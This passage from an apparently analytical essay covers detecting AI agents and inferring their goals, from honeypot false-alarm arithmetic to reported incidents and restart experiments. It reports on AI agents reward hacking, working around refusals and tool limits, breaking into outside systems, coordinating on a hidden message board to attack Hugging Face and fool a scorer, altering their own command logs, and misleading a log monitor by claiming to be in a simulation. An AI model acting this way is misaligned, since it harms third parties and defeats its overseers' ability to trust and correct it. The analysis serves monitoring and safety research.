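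The test was also too small and narrow for its perfect scores to be very reassuring. Only 24 of the visits were by people, and the same four people made all of them. Even if those visits had been independent, a true error rate of almost 12% could have produced no errors. The scripts' visits were repeated runs of a few programs, so they don't represent the variety of bots on the internet.

These error rates matter because agents are probably a small minority of attackers. Suppose that one session in a thousand comes from an agent, and that a detector catches 90% of agents and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else. In 100,000 sessions, it flags 90 of the 100 agents and 999 of the 99,900 other visitors. Only 90 of its 1,089 alarms, or about 8%, are correct. The result depends heavily on how common agents are:

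| Share of sessions from agents | Agents flagged per million sessions | Others flagged per million sessions | Share of alarms that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in a million | 0.9 | 10,000 | 0.01% |
| 1 in a thousand | 900 | 9,990 | 8% |
| 1 in ten | 90,000 | 9,000 | 91% |

Reworr and Volkov observed eight suspected agents in eight million interactions, which is close to the first row. At a 1% false-positive rate, their honeypot would have produced about 81,000 false alarms, so its actual rate must be far lower. But a rate of one in a million would be enough to produce all eight suspected agents. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is below that, they would need about three million interactions known not to involve an agent, with no false alarms.

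A scripted bot is unlikely to send an invented command by accident, so scripts may cause almost no false alarms. False alarms are more likely to come from people who read the injection and play along. In *Hunting for AI Hackers*, Reworr wrote that the project still had to measure the method's accuracy.

A second test can help a great deal if its errors are unrelated to those of the first. If it also catches 90% of agents and flags 1% of other visitors, then both tests flag 81 agents and about ten other visitors in the 100,000 sessions, so 89% of the sessions flagged by both are agents. The honeypot's time limit doesn't help rule out bots in this way, since most respond fast enough to meet it.

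A defender can also put the honeypot where agents make up more of the visitors. Random scanners reach any server on the public internet, but few reach a decoy deep inside a private network. If one session in ten there comes from an agent, the detector in the example is right 91% of the time with the same error rates.

Researchers currently have few records suitable for measuring false alarms. Bridges, Mitchell and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, reviewed honeypots that use language models to imitate real systems and found a similar "data desert". Honeypots on the internet mostly attract simple scripts, and studies with human attackers are small. Mittelsteadt, Kraprayoon and colleagues (2026), in a report for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, write that knowledge of how attacking agents behave is "almost entirely lacking" and recommend that existing honeypot operators start collecting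 data on these agents.

Pasquini and colleagues have started a small public deployment of their trap. It has recorded real attacks, including one that the trap attributed to the model DeepSeek-V4.1 running in the DeepSeek Harness. They had tested neither the model nor the harness, so the identification probably came from names that the agent declared. Unlike in the laboratory, nobody could check whether the identification was right.

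## Whether the same signals work on deployed AI agents

A company that runs its own AI agent already knows that software is choosing the actions and which model and harness are running. It has a log of the agent's actions and can often read the reasoning the model writes between them. The company therefore learns very little from the agent's speed. The 31-second correction that helped Sysdig recognize an LLM agent in the JADEPUFFER attack would be an ordinary bug fix in a programming agent's log.

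The company may not know what the agent is optimizing. Suppose a user asks a programming agent to repair a fault, and an automated test checks the repair. The agent can fix the fault, or it can edit the test so that it always passes. Either way, it has responded to the failed test with a change suited to that failure. The same behavior from an intruder would be good evidence of a hidden optimizer. Here the company already knows that an optimizer is present, but the agent might be serving the user's intent, the score meant to measure whether it did what the user wanted, or something else. Researchers call it reward hacking when a system raises its score without doing what the score was meant to reward.

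Feedback can change an agent's behavior within a task, across tasks or across versions of the model:

| Time scale | How feedback reaches the agent | What adaptation looks like in the logs | Harmless causes that look the same |
|---|---|---|---|
| Within a task | The model's weights stay fixed, but it reads the result of each action | After a refusal, the agent tries another way to get the same result | Persistence by permitted means; a stop command that doesn't work |
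| Across tasks | Memory, saved files or messages from other agents | A method that worked in one task soon appears in others | Users bring different tasks; copies of a model have the same idea separately |
| Across versions | Training rewards what worked | A new version uses the method at once, without searching for it | A silent update made for another reason; a changed mix of users |

### Retries within one task

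*Feedback Loops With Language Models Drive In-Context Reward Hacking* (Pan, Jones and colleagues, 2024) describes reward hacking by models with fixed weights. In one example, an agent rewrites its earlier tweets to get more engagement, and the tweets also become more toxic. In another, a banking agent that lacks the money to pay a bill moves some from another account without permission. A test that asks the model for a single answer would miss both problems, because the agent changes its behavior only after it sees a result. Heated news could also make tweets more toxic, so an observer should compare the agent with one that rewrites tweets without seeing the engagement figures.

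Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (9 October 2026) describes more recent cases. Some Claude models worked around a restriction to reach data that required a token or a fee. Others used URL-shortening services to get around limits in their web-fetching tool. Anthropic says the cases it found had minimal real-world impact, and it leaves out many details to protect the organizations involved.

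An agent that switches to a shortened URL right after a refusal is probably reacting to the refusal, since the shortened URL leads to the same page as the full one. If the agent had used shortened URLs from the start, this could be a habit, like the nonsense words that some spam software inserts by default.

Some unwanted actions involve no adaptation. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) describes another case from the October report, in which Claude Haiku 4.5 was assigned to invent and perform example tasks on random web pages. The model sent an invented tip through a police form. Its instructions banned logging in, entering personal data and submitting anything destructive, but they "did not rule out form submissions". The published details mention no earlier refusal that could have prompted the action. A monitor that looked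 only for changes after failures would have missed this case, but one that read the form's content could have caught it.

In September, Anthropic published a longer assessment of four incidents in which Claude models broke into real systems during security exercises. Each model had to find a piece of secret data, called the flag, on a simulated target. The models were told in their instructions that they had no internet access, but a configuration error had given them access.

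One of these models, Claude Mythos 5, tried to publish a malicious package on PyPI, the public repository for Python software, because it had read that a user at the simulated company would install a package with that name. It needed an email address to register, and over more than 1,300 actions it tried many email providers, looked for a phone number and, briefly, for money to pay for one, until it found a provider that worked. The obstacles changed its methods but not the result it was working towards. The action log shows this without any timing data, and it is the same structure that Sysdig found in JADEPUFFER. In this case the result was still the one set by the task, since Anthropic found no sign of goals beyond the exercise.

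An agent can also persist because a software fault keeps it from stopping. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally made its target unreachable and later broke into someone else's computer. It had tried to abandon the exercise as soon as it recognized that the task was impossible, and it tried seven more times later, but a fault in the harness prevented it from stopping. The computer's owner might have concluded that the intruder badly wanted something there. The fault doesn't excuse the break-in, but it makes the model's persistence poor evidence of how much it wanted the exercise's flag.

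### Lessons that pass between tasks

The best-documented case of agents learning from one another is the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI was running tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which an agent must retrieve a flag by breaking into a program through one specified flaw. The agents were supposed to work separately. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) examined about 1,300 of the agents' logs, including their written reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files that agents had shared. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, which evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, an AI safety organization.

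The benchmark's developers estimate that 30% to 40% of its tasks are impossible. On 8 July, an agent with an impossible task found that it could leave messages for other agents in a shared store of software packages. About 1,200 agents used this message board over the next five days, and about 700 of them took part in the attack on Hugging Face.

Lessons spread quickly on the board. Within an hour of the first message, one agent posted an idea for calculating the flags without breaking into anything. According to Greenblatt's summary of the investigation for Redwood Research (2026), the agents had a cheat for the whole benchmark within four hours. About ten hours after the board began, the agent that had started it gave its notes to a new agent with the same task and a larger budget.

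Some agents near the end of their budgets left scripts to report on the scoring program after the agents had stopped. An agent could gain nothing from such a script and risked failing its own task if the script malfunctioned. The scripts make sense only as part of a search by the group, so the board was a better unit to study than any single agent. Similarly, Storm's controller was a better unit to study than the infected computers.

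It is harder to show that one agent learned from another when both run the same model, because they may have the same idea independently. Two spammers who start using the same odd trick within a day, by contrast, have probably shared software or advice. On the evening of 9 July, an agent created a personal mailbox on the board, which nobody used. About five hours later, a second agent had the same idea, and Wijk and colleagues believe it had not copied the first. The clearest copying came about eight hours after that, when an agent examined somebody's mailbox, wrote in its reasoning that it would use the new convention, and made its own. From the dates alone, these events would look like the spread of a single invention.

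The time at which agents change their behavior can be a useful signal here, although response latency isn't. On the morning of 11 July, an agent confirmed that it could read files on Hugging Face's servers. The share of the board's agents that had joined the attack then rose from about 20% to over 90%. The agents had started their tasks on different days, so if each had worked alone, they would probably have turned to Hugging Face at different times. A change at the same hour across many runs that started at different times therefore suggests a shared cause.

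That cause need not be a message. Around 01:30 on 12 July, a large fraction of the agents stopped at the same time, and the attack faded. Wijk and colleagues think an external process probably ended the runs. Hugging Face could easily have interpreted the stop as a retreat, although it didn't lock out the remaining agents until 13 July.

An earlier episode shows how a harmless-looking repeat can be mistaken for a reaction, or a reaction for a harmless repeat. On 4 July, agents from previous runs sent so much traffic to the package store that it failed, which prompted a security investigation. The agents were detected because of the volume of their activity, not its speed or purpose. On 6 July, OpenAI replaced the store with a fresh copy, which erased the messages agents had left there. New runs began on the evening of 7 July, and about 20 hours later the agents were exchanging messages again.

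The new agents were probably not reacting to the erasure, although this looks like a response to it with a latency of about two days. The logs of their runs begin after the replacement, so they had probably never seen the old messages. They met the same kind of obstacle with the same kind of opening available, and found the same solution.

### What the agents were trying to improve

From Hugging Face's side, the attack looked like an attempt to steal data. The agents' reasoning suggests that most of them wanted information about how OpenAI scored the benchmark. Wijk and colleagues had a language model classify the reasons given by 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour:

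| Reason found in the agent's reasoning | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| A solution to the task, or records of earlier attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or passwords | 66 |
| Exploring what was there | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

Most agents had several motives. About 60 of the agents were mainly after the scorer, and about 30 were mainly after solutions or earlier attempts. The main motive can't be inferred from an agent's actions, because an agent would download the same private dataset for either purpose. The investigators did not have time to check the classifications in detail, and they say the two main motives were often hard to tell apart.

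The agents had also misunderstood the scorer. They had read the ExploitGym paper and concluded that a second model would read their logs to check whether they had found the flag by the intended method. Hundreds of agents spent days looking for ways to fool this check. OpenAI had not installed one, so an agent could have submitted its calculated flag on the first evening and received full marks.

An observer who knew the real scoring rule but saw only the agents' actions might have concluded that the agents did not care about the score, since they passed up an easy way to raise it. A revealed preference test like the one for radars would lead to the same mistake if it used the real rewards instead of the rewards the agents expected, which their messages and reasoning show.

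These records have faults too. In at least 96 of the logs, about 7%, an agent had made the record show a different command from the one that ran. All the cases Wijk and colleagues found were small tests, and the agents seemed uninterested in altering their reasoning. There was also so much text that the investigators had to rely on GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had taken part in the attack, to read most of it. They noticed that it often adopted the viewpoint of the agent it was reading about, and they could not rule out that some of its analysis was deliberately misleading.

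### What training carries from one version to the next

OpenAI researchers told the investigators that the models involved had tended to improvise message boards since at least May. If agents that used a board in training solved more tasks or cheated more successfully, training would have rewarded the habit. Later versions would then look for a board sooner, even without access to old messages. This could explain how the new agents in July made contact within a day, but the investigation did not cover training. The Decoder reports that METR wants future investigations to examine whether particular training runs reinforced the misbehavior.

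A company could look for this in its logs by counting the actions each version takes before it first tries the method. A version that learned it by trial and error within the task would fail a few times first, while one that learned it in training might start with it. The count is useful only if the tasks, tools and instructions stay the same, since a new tool that lists shared files would also make the board easier to find.

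An experiment by Anthropic comes closer to isolating the effect of training. Anthropic built a simplified simulation of the Hugging Face attack and tested eight of its models in it, none of which attacked. A variant of Claude Opus 4.8 with extra training in an environment that encouraged reward hacking attacked in 38% of runs (margin of error about 26% to 52%). The ordinary Opus 4.8 was among the eight, so the extra training is the most likely cause of the difference. Anthropic deliberately made the simulation easy to break into, so the result measures willingness rather than skill. It also doesn't show that OpenAI's models acquired the behavior in the same way.

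Training can also reduce unwanted behavior. Anthropic measured biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in whatever way lets it continue. On a scale from 1 to 10, where 10 is worst, Claude Opus 5 averaged about 4.4 early in reinforcement learning and 1.7 near the end, though nobody was tracking this measure at the time.

Comparisons between released versions depend heavily on which behavior the company measures. In a simulated exercise whose only solution was out of bounds, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82% of runs, compared with 39% for Opus 4.8. But Mythos 5 did slightly better on biased reasoning, averaging about 4 compared with about 4.6 for Opus 4.8, where lower is better. A company that tracked only the reasoning score would have recorded an improvement while severely harmful actions in the exercise became more common.

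### Changing the score or the restriction

The interventional definition of an agent suggests a direct way to test what an agent is optimizing, which is to change one possible target while holding the others fixed and see whether the behavior changes. For the programming agent, the company could keep the user's request the same but stop counting the automated test toward the agent's score. If the agent then stops editing the test and repairs the fault, the score was probably driving its behavior. The company could also keep the score and state clearly that the user doesn't want anyone to edit the test. If the agent edits it anyway, it is optimizing for the passing result over the user's wishes.

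The agent must be able to learn about the change. If OpenAI had altered its real scoring program in July without the agents finding out, they would have kept trying to fool the one they imagined. To test how quickly they adapted, OpenAI would have had to change what they could read about the program.

Anthropic ran similar tests on its own incidents. It restarted a model from a point in the original log, changed the information the model saw, and recorded what the model did next. In one incident, Claude Opus 4.7 had attacked a real company whose name was almost the same as the fictional target's. The table shows the share of restarted runs in which the model accessed the real company's system.

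| Information added | Runs that accessed the real system |
|---|---|
| None | 69% |
| A registration record showing an established business | 67% |
| A notice on the system that access is not permitted | 23% |
| A message from the operator that prohibits access | 0% |

A registration record proving that the company was real barely changed the rate, but a notice prohibiting the activity lowered it by 46 points. The percentages are consistent with 48 runs per row. If that is the number, the experiment could have missed a drop of up to 20 points from the registration record, but the drop after the notice is far too large to be chance. In most of the remaining 23% of runs, the model only read pages or data. Its behavior therefore followed what it took to be permission, which it had assumed without checking.

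Mythos 5 responded differently. Shortly before it committed to the malicious package, new evidence that the internet was real raised the share of runs in which it wrote that it might be from about 11% to 88%. The share in which it acted outside the exercise stayed at about 45%, so its actions did not change with its stated beliefs. An unambiguous message that the host was on the public internet did stop it from uploading the package by the original route, but in 22% of runs it then looked for a simulated place to upload it.

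An internal research model had attacked outsiders after its assigned target shut down. Anthropic restarted it with instructions that allowed it to end a broken task without penalty if it had a valid reason. In every run, it then gave up within four turns of discovering the shutdown. From the original log, an observer might have inferred a strong drive to get the flag. The experiment suggests that the model kept going to avoid failing the task, or simply because it had not been told it could stop. The new instructions removed the penalty and gave it permission to stop at the same time, so the experiment can't show which mattered.

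All these tests share a weakness. A restarted model sees the harmful actions it has already taken and may continue partly because of them. Starting from the beginning avoids this but requires a simulated internet. In those simulations, every severely harmful run involved a model that had correctly described its surroundings as fake in some way.

### Measures of goal-directedness

In 2024, MacDermott, Fox and colleagues proposed a measure that could put a number on such results, in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*. They ask how much better an observer can predict a system's choices by assuming that it pursues a particular goal than by guessing at random. For a single choice among n options, with U(a) as the value of option a under the proposed goal, the observer assumes that the system picks a with probability

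p(a) ∝ exp(β · U(a))

A larger β means that the system picks the best option more reliably. The measure is

G = the highest value, over all β, of the average of [ ln p(a) − ln(1/n) ]

where the average covers the choices that the system really made. If the goal is no help in predicting them, G is zero. With two options and perfect prediction, it is ln 2, or 0.69.

The figures for Opus 4.7 illustrate this. Suppose one proposed goal is to find the flag regardless of permission, and another is to find it unless somebody has prohibited access. Without a prohibition, both goals predict that the model will access the real system. It did so in about 68% of the runs in the first two rows of the table, so both goals get the same G, 0.06. No number of additional runs without a prohibition would distinguish the two goals.

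The goals make different predictions once the two rows with prohibitions are included. If all rows count equally and each choice matters equally to the model, the goal that respects prohibitions predicts 78% of the choices and has a G of 0.17, while the other goal's G is close to zero. The measure can therefore separate two goals only if someone has observed the agent in situations where they predict different choices, and it can compare only the goals that the observer has thought of. For example, an observer of OpenAI's agents could not have identified their goal from a list that lacked "fool a scorer that reads the logs".

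*Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (Everitt, Garbacea and colleagues, 2025) instead measures how fully a model uses its abilities to reach a goal it has been given. It estimates those abilities from smaller parts of each task, then compares the model's performance on the whole task with what the abilities should allow. Most of the models tested fell short, and prompts that urged them to try harder had only a moderate effect.

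That result is probably out of date for the strongest agents, since the Claude models in the four incidents worked for between 10 and 34 hours on a single exercise. A high score would also not be reassuring by itself, because a model that uses all its abilities to complete a task may be the most likely to work around a restriction when the task turns out to be impossible.

### Monitoring agents for drift

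A company can run CUSUM or a related test on its agents' logs, for example on the share of tasks in which an agent works around a refusal. A change in the mix of users can set off the alarm. Suppose an agent works around refusals in 2% of ordinary tasks and 10% of impossible ones. If the share of impossible tasks rises from 5% to 30%, the overall rate rises from 2.4% to 4.4%, even though the agent would treat each task as before.

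To separate the causes, the company can give the agent the same set of test tasks every week. If the results on these tasks change, something in the model or harness has changed, perhaps through an unannounced update from the model's supplier. If only the results with real users change, the cause is more likely to be the users, their tasks, or something the agent has picked up from its memory. The company can check whether memory is the cause by running the test tasks with the accumulated memory and again with an empty one.

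Such tests need many runs, because the same model can behave very differently from one run to the next. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in nine of the 43 runs of a security exercise at the UK AI Security Institute. That is 21%, but the true rate could plausibly be from 11% to 35%. If a new version took such actions in four of 43 runs, the improvement could easily be due to chance. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 21% to 10%, the institute would need about 170 runs of each version.

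Behavior can also drift during one long task. In *Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents* (2025), Arike, Donoway and colleagues gave trading agents a goal and then exposed them to competing pressures. Every model drifted to some extent, though the best agent kept to its goal almost perfectly for more than 100,000 tokens (short pieces of text).

Anthropic found a much faster effect in the Mythos 5 incident. When the last thing the model had read was a reminder of which systems were in scope, it stopped in 90% of restarted runs. After one further turn of its own work, it stopped in 55%, and after three turns, in 40%. The model may only have been continuing what it was already doing, although in a log it would look as though it had found a reason to disregard the rule. Repeating the reminder at random intervals would help to distinguish these explanations, because a model that was only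 continuing its earlier work should stop again each time.

People and automated monitors that read an agent's logs have to decide how much to trust its reasoning. In the PyPI incident, one of Anthropic's automated monitors flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions, because the model had repeatedly written that it was in a simulation and the monitor accepted this too. The monitor flagged about 50% when the reasoning was removed. With the internal research model, however, the monitor noticed the problem only because the model had written about the harm it had caused. It flagged nothing when given only the actions and their results. A company could run the monitor on each log with and without the reasoning, and have a person examine the cases where the results differ.
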